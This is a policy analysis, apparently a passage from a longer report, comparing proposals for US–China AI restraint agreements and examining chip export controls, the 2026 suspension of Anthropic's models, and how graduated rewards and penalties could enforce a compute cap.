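Suppose American hackers disable a Chinese data centre, mistakenly believing that it hides a forbidden training run. China complains, and Washington has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain the attack. China then goes to the Council, which can find that the attack was unnecessary or disproportionate and call for sanctions, but that finding would need an American vote. Washington could apparently also veto a certificate from the technical staff, stating that the threat was over, that would otherwise oblige it to stop attacking. China would have agreed not to retaliate against attacks that met the treaty's conditions, and the two governments would disagree about whether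 this one did.

China would still have some leverage. Training runs between the two thresholds need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so each country could hold up the other's permitted work. A smaller member would have no such power and could complain but not vote, and the Council could amend the treaty without its consent. A government that had given up its own AI programme in exchange for access to permitted AI would be trusting Washington and Beijing not to narrow that access.

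The draft has rules for ending an attack, but none for lifting sanctions or returning surrendered chips once a violator complies. This omission is significant because sanctions can outlast the conduct that led to them, as Iran and Russia found.

A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It remains open to attack afterwards if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. These terms make sense if the main danger is a state that leaves in order to race, as North Korea left the NPT to build bombs. But they contain no exception for a state that leaves because another member cheated. A government deciding whether to join would have to consider that, if others cheated, it could leave only by disarming further.

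Scher and colleagues mention several stronger measures to discourage withdrawal that they left out of their proposal. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres, chips could need regular approval from several countries, or members could move important equipment to third countries. These measures could also penalise a member that attacked a complying partner, much like the deposits of chips described earlier.

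### Starting with smaller promises

An appendix to the draft describes how the two governments might work up to it, as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation:

1. Their leaders declare a "No First Use" policy for AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of large training runs. Countries begin pooling resources, so that each can benefit from AI without a programme of its own.
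3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect.

Two more stages cover research on the dangers of superintelligence and, eventually, building it safely.

This order eases one difficulty with compellence, since each government would receive a promise and have time to see whether the other kept it before giving up any training runs of its own. The dialogue and incident channel of 2026 resemble parts of the second stage, but Washington and Beijing set them up without the first-stage pledge.

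The pledge would also protect less than its name suggests. The examples of critical infrastructure are power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks and election systems. They don't include AI data centres, although an attack on the grid that supplies one might count. The pledge covers only attacks driven by AI, so human hackers could corrupt a rival's training run without breaking it.

### A pledge not to attack

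Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, starts with an assurance. The United States and China would make "formal commitments not to preempt the other's AI progress". Washington could adopt this as official doctrine and be open about its military posture. The two countries could also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that look like an attempt to subjugate others.

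The plan includes no threats against countries that develop AI and no limits on its development. Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind. A country would therefore get the same pledge whether it slowed down or sped up. In the earlier model, the pledge lowers t as well as s. If the chance of attack falls from 50 to 25 per cent for a state that races, and from 30 to 15 per cent for one that holds back, both are safer, but the advantage of holding back shrinks from 20 points to 10. The pledge would make war less likely without giving any state a new reason to accept a compute cap.

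An unconditional pledge, such as a promise never to attack data centres pre-emptively, has the advantage of leaving less to argue about than a conditional one. Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba stayed informal partly because he and Khrushchev disagreed about whether its conditions had been met.

Mazarr doesn't expect the pledges to hold by themselves, because he sees too little trust between the United States and China. He relies mostly on resilience. Each country would hide, disperse and defend its AI facilities, protect its power and water systems, and keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape punishment. If one side broke its pledge, the victim would punish it. That could work between these two countries, but a smaller country might have little to retaliate with.

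The plan also depends on AI advancing gradually and unevenly, so that neither country ever faces a single moment of defeat. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts see no such moment approaching and expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He accepts that governments might think differently if a single profound threshold appeared. So the pledges would be most reliable when neither side had much reason to break them. Mazarr's answer to that weakness is resilience, and in a crisis the plan would rely on it almost entirely.

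The three plans conflict on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want them remote and unfortified, so that rivals can sabotage them. Scher and his co-authors want chips in a manageable number of monitored sites, which are also easier to disable. Mazarr wants them dispersed, concealed and hardened. If the United States hid its data centres to feel safer from attack, inspectors would have more trouble counting its chips, and China might conclude that the Americans were preparing to race in secret.

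### A share of the benefits

Other writers would offer states that hold back a share of what advanced AI produces. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the United States first make its lead unmistakable and then offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's internal affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on preventing the technology's spread.

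Four months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a similar bargain in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would use its control of the chip supply to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to a growing number of countries in return for their support. Eventually even the coalition's adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing with it.

Both offers depend on the leader being far ahead, when it can get the best terms but has the least need to keep them. This commitment problem affects the two halves of Aschenbrenner's offer differently. Sharing would become cheap if AI made the leader much richer. If its yearly output rose from 100 to 1,000, a gift of 50 would cost it 5 per cent of its income, and a new medicine might cost almost nothing to share. Greater wealth wouldn't make a promise of non-interference easier to keep in the same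 way, because the leader would be giving up a power it had only just acquired. Neither writer names an outside party that could enforce the bargain.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes tying trade benefits to a standard that outsiders could check. An international body would certify countries whose AI regulation met agreed safety rules. Participating governments could then refuse to sell AI hardware to uncertified countries, or to import goods made with those countries' AI. A certified country could use its certificate to show that a refusal to trade with it was unjustified, but the certificate would not require anyone to sell to it.

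In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), a paper from the British research organisation GovAI, Claire Dennis and colleagues distinguish three motives governments might have for sharing benefits: economic development, technological independence for poorer countries, and geopolitical aims such as winning partners in AI governance. The third fits most naturally with rewarding states for accepting limits. A benefit meant to reduce poverty should reach poor countries whatever their AI policy, and withdrawing it to punish a government would hurt the people it was meant to help.

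### What China has asked for

Chinese official statements emphasise access to technology more than protection from attack. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive blocs, technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

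If these statements are read as terms for a deal, they imply that the US would end its chip controls and Beijing would have a large role in writing the rules. They don't specify a limit on training that China would accept in return.

China's nuclear policy suggests that Beijing might find an unconditional pledge like Mazarr's familiar, and distrust one that lapsed whenever Washington judged that China had cheated. Since 1964 China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has urged the other nuclear powers to join a treaty making the same promise. Its 1995 promise not to use nuclear weapons against countries without them also had no exceptions. American governments have long refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first, partly to reassure their allies, so they might resist a similar pledge on AI.

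How much assurance China would want depends on what it expects AI to do. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. He also expects China to worry that the United States would interfere in its government if it gained a decisive lead. Both are outside views of Chinese thinking. If the doubters prevail, Beijing would place little value on a promise not to exploit superintelligence and much more on relief from chip controls. If they change their minds, the promise could quickly become the more valuable of the two.

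The draft treaty matches the official Chinese position better than the other proposals, because it gives Beijing a veto and presumes that chip sales will go ahead. But a two-member council is hard to reconcile with China's insistence that all countries have equal rights, and Beijing would have to explain the arrangement to the developing countries whose support it has sought.

### The proposals side by side

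| Proposal | Threat | Promise for holding back | Who would enforce the promise | If the promiser breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Sabotage, up to physical strikes | Less risk of mistaken attack, and perhaps shared benefits later | Each state for itself | The victim may hit back, if it can tell what happened |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Sanctions, loss of chips, attack | Permitted AI, chip sales, limits on attacks | A US-China council | The council reviews it, but either country can block a finding |
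| Resilient Equilibrium (Mazarr) | None for developing AI | No pre-emptive attack, with or without limits | Each state for itself | The victim retaliates |
| Aschenbrenner and Amodei, 2024 | Exclusion by a stronger coalition | Shared benefits; Aschenbrenner adds non-interference | The leader | No penalty |

The proposals most often omit a penalty that the state breaking its promise can't block. MAIM and Resilient Equilibrium leave punishment to the victim, whose ability to punish may shrink the longer it holds back. The draft treaty comes closest because it requires a review of every attack, but it gives the attacker a veto if the attacker is the United States or China. Barring the accused from voting would not solve this, because the council would have only two members and the accuser would then decide alone. The council would need at least one more member that both countries trusted, and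 none of these proposals identifies a candidate.

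## Can chips and model access serve as rewards?

Proposals for AI agreements often suggest rewarding restraint with advanced chips or access to powerful AI. In 2025 and 2026 the United States repeatedly loosened and tightened foreign access to both. Other governments' reactions give some idea of how much they would value such rewards, although the United States was not trying to reward anyone for limiting AI development.

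### What the United States sold, and for what

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train large AI models. Since 2022 the United States has barred it from selling its best chips to China, so Nvidia has made weaker versions for that market. The Trump administration halted exports of one of these, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China.

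On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, and that AMD could sell a comparable chip. The government would take 25 per cent (JD Supra, 2026). The following month BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that licenses sensitive exports, put the decision into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It had previously presumed that it would refuse licence applications for these chips, but now judges each one separately.

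Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on H200 shipments to China. They could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States, and Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers. The US government's 25 per cent share became a tariff on chips entering the United States for testing.

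None of these conditions required the Chinese government to limit its AI programme. The closest thing to a demand on China came in July 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the H20 decision as part of a trade deal involving Chinese rare-earth magnets. The Congressional Research Service notes that some former American officials objected to trading security decisions for trade concessions or revenue, because the United States had previously refused to bargain with China on those terms.

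So the sales don't reward restraint, and they make it harder to offer chips as a reward later. If China can get H200s by paying a fee, it doesn't need to accept a compute cap to get them.

### Why few of the chips reached China

Two months after Trump's announcement, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved exports of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that the two manufacturers had asked to sell (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). But in July a senior commerce official told Congress that very few H200s had been shipped (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

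Sales then picked up. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping the chips, without saying why.

Three days later, Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" from China as the country tried to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times. International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* instead linked the halt to growing scrutiny in Washington. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned on 12 November, during an investigation involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms.

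Weak demand is at best part of the explanation. Nvidia and AMD are unlikely to have applied to sell 3.4 million chips without interested customers. Financial Express also relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion would pay for fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 to $30,000 each. But even a much smaller stockpile would suggest that Chinese companies wanted the chips and their government was holding the shipments back. The government did let some in, since several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000.

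On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had "back doors" that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. The regulator pointed to American proposals to build location tracking into exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no proof. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia left H20 sales to China out of its next forecast, citing "geopolitical issues", according to Fortune (2025).

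The regulator may also have had commercial motives, because a security scare helps Chinese chipmakers. But its question would come up again if an agreement rewarded China with chips that have hardware-enabled guarantees, which are designed to let outsiders enforce rules on the chips.

### The November 2026 rules on rented chips

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to restrict this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

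The rule can also apply to chips data centres installed years ago, and operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. Some data centres will probably turn away Chinese customers they could lawfully serve, much as banks overcomplied with sanctions.

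Bessent argued that it made little sense to forbid selling a chip to a Chinese company that could rent the same chip abroad, according to Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*. That is a reasonable defence of the rule, but a Chinese company that rented chips because it could not lawfully buy them may lose access without having changed its behaviour.

### Why refuse a useful chip?

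In July 2025 Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough chips that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". This gives the Chinese government good reason to ask what will happen once its developers depend on American technology.

Suppose using American chips would be worth 10 units a year more to China than using its own. Relying on them would slow the growth of its chip industry, so a sudden cut-off would cause a loss of 60 units. If China thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a cut-off in any year, the expected value of the chips is 10 − 6 = 4 units a year. If it thinks the chance is 25 per cent, the expected value is 10 − 15 = −5, and it should refuse the chips even if they were free.

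Offering more chips may not help. If doubling the offer doubles both the benefit and China's dependence, China's expected loss at a 25 per cent chance of a cut-off rises from 5 to 10. The United States would do better to reduce the chance of a cut-off. Its record on maintaining access is poor, since it halted H20 exports to China in April 2025 and restricted access to rented chips 19 months later.

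This also suggests why Chinese companies and their government might disagree. A company that buys H200s gets better chips immediately, while a weaker domestic industry mostly hurts others.

China may have had other motives, such as holding out for Nvidia's newest chips. But some of its companies are moving to Chinese chips. Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China* reports that DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's processors. Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in chips. If so, refusing American ones would be a sacrifice, which suggests that Beijing takes the risk of dependence seriously.

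### The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from using its two most capable models. To comply, the company disabled both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order. The order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular advanced model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

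Fable 5 was for the general public, while a smaller group of users had Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic said the letter gave no detailed reason, and that officials seemed worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable from helping hackers. The company called the problem minor and said other public models could do the same things, though it had a commercial interest in saying so.

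In late June the US government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on rules for future models and report malicious use. Lutnick wrote that he could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

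No foreign government had caused the suspension, and none could end it by changing its behavior, because the conditions all applied to Anthropic. Allies lost access along with rivals, and European politicians began to talk about an American "kill switch".

In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) argues that the fears are overblown. He thinks officials reacted hastily with the only tool they had, and that a government trying to coerce its allies would choose something less harmful to its own most profitable companies. The quick reversal supports this view. But a company that relies on a model loses as much from a hasty order as from a hostile one, so the risk of a cut-off includes both.

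Reiners also reports that when the EU's top digital official visited Washington around the end of June, his main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models. He left without even an informal promise. If a close trading partner can't get such a guarantee, China has little reason to expect one.

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted Europe to build its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete, and proposed securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. This would give Europe something to withhold in return. European companies still want American models, however, and Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found that most put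 performance ahead of independence.

### What would make a reward usable?

A reward for restraint has to depend on conduct that the agreement specifies in advance, such as a year without a training run above the cap. If the United States rewarded China with chips, it would have to stop selling China the same chips on other terms, which Nvidia would presumably oppose.

The benefit should also be hard to cut off for unrelated reasons, but easy to cut off if the recipient cheats. These aims conflict if the government supplying the chips decides on its own when to stop. An agreement could meet both aims by letting that government suspend long-term chip licences only after inspectors report a violation. A dispute over Taiwan or tariffs would then not be a valid reason to stop shipments.

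American law would have to support using chips as rewards. In December 2025 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill requiring the government to notify Congress of chip sales to adversaries if the chips are at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). A president's promise of chips would be more believable if Congress had approved the sales as part of the agreement.

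Finally, the government that has to comply must want the reward. Demand from Chinese companies is not enough if Beijing can stop the chips at the border. Negotiators could offer a choice of benefits that the United States would be about equally willing to provide. China might prefer chip-making equipment, which would reduce its dependence on foreign chips, but that equipment is among the things Washington would least like to sell.

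### Would the reward strengthen the rival?

Critics can object that chips are what an AI agreement tries to limit. The Commerce Department approved chip sales to companies including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military, according to PBS News. The sales did not limit what these companies could train.

By a rough estimate, 50,000 H200s given as a reward could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 17 hours. An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and the estimate assumes that a large cluster achieves a third of that. Inspectors who visited once a week could miss the whole run, so they would need to control the connections between chips or monitor them continuously.

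Even chips that never leave a monitored hospital could help a military programme by freeing other chips for it. So a chip reward is safe only if inspectors can account for most of the recipient's computing capacity, including the chips it makes itself.

The Trump administration argued that refusing to sell chips to China would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. This argument has some force for an agreement too, because outsiders can count exported chips more easily than Chinese-made ones and can stop supplying replacements if China cheats. That control makes the reward safer for the United States, but it requires China to depend on foreign chips, which China is trying to avoid.

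On balance, the objection is a good reason not to deliver large numbers of chips before verification works. It is weaker once inspectors can enforce a cap, as long as the reward is small enough to leave the balance between the two countries roughly unchanged.

### Rented computing power and scientific results

Renting chips to a restrained state would be safer than handing them over, because the host could see how many chips the state was using and for how long, and could stop a forbidden run. The host would still have to limit the length of each job as well as the number of chips, since the 750 H200s that the November rule allows without a licence would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 46 days.

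Rented chips are also the easiest to cut off, as the November rule showed. Placing them in a third country would help only if that country could refuse an American demand to switch them off. Since the American rule applies to data centres worldwide, the agreement would need an explicit exemption from it.

Access to models has the same weakness and is probably worth less to China, which has strong models of its own. Many of these are open-weight, meaning users can download them and run them on their own computers, so nobody can switch them off from abroad.

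Medical and scientific results would avoid most of these problems. If an American laboratory used AI to develop a drug and gave a restrained country the right and the knowledge to make it, the country could keep making it regardless of its relations with the United States. The drug would do little to help the country train a larger model.

But the United States could not take the knowledge back if the country cheated, and it could not use results as a reward if it published them for everyone. It could share new results every year and stop after a violation, though stopping would also harm patients. A government that expects AI to decide which country dominates the others would not give up its programme for a few medicines. The offer would appeal more to countries with no realistic prospect of building the most advanced AI, because they would be giving up much less.

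## What would a schedule of rewards and penalties look like?

Rewards such as chips or medicines are useful only if each government knows in advance what it must do to receive them and what would make them stop. An agreement could set this out in a schedule. Rewards would grow as each side does more, while penalties would start small, rise with repeated or more serious violations, and fall when the violator corrects them.

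### Why start with a penalty too small to deter?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent years comparing groups of fishers, herders and irrigators who shared a resource and made their own rules for using it. She looked for specific rules that the long-lasting groups had in common and found none, but she did identify eight broader principles (Ostrom, in *Property Rights and Land Policies*, Ingram and Hong, 2009).

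One principle is that somebody who breaks a rule usually receives a mild penalty first and heavier ones later. This puzzled Ostrom, who had studied policing for 15 years. According to the economics of crime, a penalty deters only if the expected loss is greater than the gain from the offence. The first penalty in many of her cases was far too low to meet that condition.

She concluded that the first penalty serves mainly to inform people. The offender, who may have made a mistake or had a bad year, learns that somebody noticed and that the neighbours still trust him. The neighbours learn that monitors catch people who cheat. Many people follow such rules only while they believe others do, so ignoring a small breach can lead one user after another to stop cooperating.

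Michael Cox reviewed 33 studies that had tested Ostrom's principles. He judged 24 of them moderately or highly supportive and only one strongly negative. This is good evidence for the principles as a set, but weak evidence for graduated penalties on their own. A mild first penalty might achieve little without other principles in the set, such as monitors who answer to the users and a quick, cheap way to settle disputes.

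The comparison with irrigation also has a limit. Farmers can be lenient with a neighbour who steals water for one night because the theft doesn't give him power over them, but a government's first serious breach of a compute cap might be enough to give it power over the other parties.

### Small steps that invite a reply

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a gradual approach to conciliation called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. A government announces a small friendly step, carries it out on schedule without waiting for an agreement, and invites its rival to reciprocate. If the rival does, the next step is larger. Throughout, the government keeps its ability to defend itself and resists any attempt to exploit these steps.

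President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. That August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The gesture may have helped, but the superpowers had been negotiating a test ban for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had given both a reason to finish.

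Pauly finds that offering inducements step by step guards against deception and can build trust when the other side reciprocates. Washington could try this by suspending its November 2026 rule on rented chips for six months and inviting Beijing to declare one large data centre. If Beijing did nothing, the United States would reinstate the rule and would have lost little. GRIT can start an exchange between governments that distrust each other, but a formal agreement also needs rules for what happens when one of them cheats.

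### Should an agreement manage violations or punish them?

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states tend to keep their treaties. Officials have little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every obligation, and they normally follow a rule once it exists. States also have some interest in a treaty because they helped to write it. Chayes and Chayes call this tendency to comply a working assumption, since nobody can measure compliance in general. They ask, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

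On this view, many violations are not deliberate. The treaty may be unclear, the government may lack the money or skill to comply, or social and economic conditions may have changed. Sanctions are costly and hard to organise, so Chayes and Chayes would rather settle disputes by consultation, help states that can't comply, and make each state's conduct easier to see. They think a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance.

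Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally good but doubted the explanation. They suggested that states may comply so well because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They compared this to a school board member who supports cuts to orchestra rehearsals and is delighted that her district's orchestras make about as few mistakes as those of a rival district that made no cuts, without considering that her orchestras may now be choosing easier music.

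Downs and colleagues measure the depth of a treaty by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising tariffs for a number of periods. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. As the cut deepens, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even a threat to punish for ever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

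The Washington Naval Treaty, signed in 1922, was unusually ambitious and suffered many violations. It allowed converted aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000, and Japan often broke the rules in secret. Ambiguity explains some of these breaches, but the navies knew how much their ships weighed. American officials suspected some of Japan's violations, but domestic politics kept them from responding effectively.

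The nuclear treaties of the late Cold War are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The INF treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles and START cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent, though neither had strong provisions for punishing violations. They reply that the Soviet Union had changed and no longer wanted so many weapons, so the cuts were shallower than they look. This is plausible for START, signed in 1991, but less so for the INF treaty, signed in 1987 before the Cold War ended.

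Trade offers the clearest example of enforcement growing stronger as commitments deepen. Under the earlier world trade rules, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, which adopts a ruling unless all members agree to reject it. The new system still depended on having enough judges. From 2017 the United States blocked new appointments to the organisation's appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear new cases. A government that lost a ruling could then stall by appealing.

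A compute cap that stopped companies from training the models they were planning would be deep in this sense, so Downs and colleagues' warning applies to large violations. Chayes and Chayes are probably right about smaller ones. Rules for counting the computation in a training run will be ambiguous, and honest companies will sometimes count wrongly. An agreement therefore needs one procedure that treats errors patiently and another that punishes secret training runs severely, though inspectors will not always know at first whether they have found an error or a secret run.

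### The ladder in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention already has a procedure that leads from a polite question to the United Nations:

1. A member that suspects another can ask it to explain, and the other must reply within ten days.
2. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the member can ask the treaty's Executive Council to obtain a better one.
3. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, which gives inspectors short-notice access to a suspected site in another member's territory. The Council can stop this only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.
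4. If a violator doesn't put things right, the full membership can suspend its rights and recommend collective penalties.
5. In grave cases the members can refer the matter to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

The lower steps are easy to use, but the upper ones have been slow. No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. In April 2020 investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, four years after the attacks. During those four years, Russia used its Security Council veto to end an earlier joint investigation.

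The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* copies much of this procedure and speeds it up. A suspected country would have to admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the United States and China would both have to consent to each inspection first, so either could block an inspection of itself. The older rule is better here because an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

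### A schedule for two countries

The schedule below is the author's illustration. Its figures are invented, and no government has proposed it. In it, the United States and China agree to a compute cap in four stages, and each places a share of its advanced chips in a third country as collateral. As rewards, the United States licenses Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, and China licenses exports of the rare-earth magnets that American manufacturers need.

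| Stage | Act required | How inspectors check | Reward released | Collateral held | Penalty for a serious breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare (months 1–6) | List all large data centres and advanced chips | Chipmakers' sales records and satellite images | A pledge not to attack listed sites, and one-year licences | 2% of each side's chips | Loss of collateral and licences, and no second stage |
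| 2. Freeze (months 7–18) | Train nothing larger than before | Inspectors and power meters at the largest sites | Two-year licences | 6% | The same, and the run stops |
| 3. Cap (months 19–48) | Keep every run below an agreed number of operations | Monitors on the links between chips, and challenge inspections | Five-year licences and shared medical results | 13% | The same, and inspectors supervise deletion of the model |
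| 4. Maintain (from year 5) | Keep the cap, and put all new chips in monitored sites | Counts of chips leaving factories | Licences that renew each year unless a violation stops them | 13% | The same, and the other side may leave the cap |

A panel of five would decide disputes by majority. Each of the two countries would appoint one member, and the other three would come from countries that both accept. Finding those three would be hard, but they would remove the veto that each government has in the draft treaty.

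Minor breaches carry lighter penalties. A company that miscounts a training run by a few per cent corrects its records and pays a small fee. The fee doubles each time the company repeats the error and returns to its original level after two years without a breach.

Three clauses protect a side that keeps the rules. The first, against new demands, says neither government may make licences or collateral depend on anything outside the agreement, such as tariffs or Taiwan. Under the second, a government that wants a stricter cap must negotiate it separately and offer something new in return. Under the third, a government that stops a licence for any reason outside the agreement commits a serious breach and forfeits its own collateral.

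A second clause guards against false accusations. The accuser must first raise its suspicion in private, and nobody loses anything until two independent checks agree. If a challenge inspection finds nothing, the accuser pays for the interrupted work. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a milder version of this rule, under which its Council can consider making a member that abuses inspections pay.

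The third clause covers withdrawal. A government that leaves must give 12 months' notice and keep to the cap during that time. The other side is released at once, gets its collateral back, and keeps its existing licences until they expire. The host locks the leaver's chips for three years, unless the panel has found that the other side cheated first. In the draft treaty, by contrast, a state that left because others had cheated would still have to give up its large chip clusters.

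### Does the schedule hold on paper?

In the earlier model, a state complies when (t − s)P + R > V. Here t is the chance that it loses its collateral and rewards if it cheats, s is the chance that it loses them even though it complied, P is the punishment, R is the reward for complying, and V is what it would gain by cheating. But a state that cheats in secret keeps collecting rewards until inspectors catch it, so the loss of rewards is part of P, and the condition becomes (t − s)P > V.

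Suppose each check catches 60 per cent of violations in the first stage, and 70, 80 and 90 per cent in the three later stages. Each check also wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest behaviour. Because two checks must agree, t in the first stage is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, and s is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01.

| Stage | t | s | Collateral | Rewards | Pressure to comply, (t − s)P | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
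| 1. Declare | 0.36 | 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 2. Freeze | 0.49 | 0.01 | 30 | 20 | 24 | 15 |
| 3. Cap | 0.64 | 0.01 | 65 | 35 | 63 | 40 |
| 4. Maintain | 0.81 | 0.01 | 65 | 35 | 80 | 50 |

The pressure exceeds V at every stage, but only because checks improve and collateral increases before the demands grow. If the two governments went straight to the cap with first-stage checks and collateral, the pressure would be 7 and V would be 40. This illustrates Downs and colleagues' point that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

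### Test 1: an ambiguous violation

Suppose that during the third stage, power meters at an American data centre record more electricity than its declared work should need, and the company says it was repeating a failed run. If one site in 20 is cheating, one check of 1,000 sites would flag 40 of the 50 cheating sites and 95 of the 950 honest ones, so a flagged site is about 70 per cent likely to be innocent.

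If a second check agrees with the first, the chance that the United States is innocent falls to 23 per cent, and a third lowers it to 4 per cent. The response can become more severe as the evidence grows. After one flag, China asks for an explanation. After two, the host switches off the American collateral, a step it can reverse. After three, the United States loses the collateral permanently.

Baker and colleagues suggest similar steps for ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks, such as letting inspectors read code. In extreme cases, a country could have to turn off some of its data centres while the investigation continues.

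Even if every penalty had to wait for three flags, the threat would still be strong enough in the third stage, where the pressure would be 51, above 40. In the first stage, where the checks are weaker, the pressure would fall to 4.3, below the V of 5. The governments should therefore require fewer flags early on and keep the penalties small and reversible.

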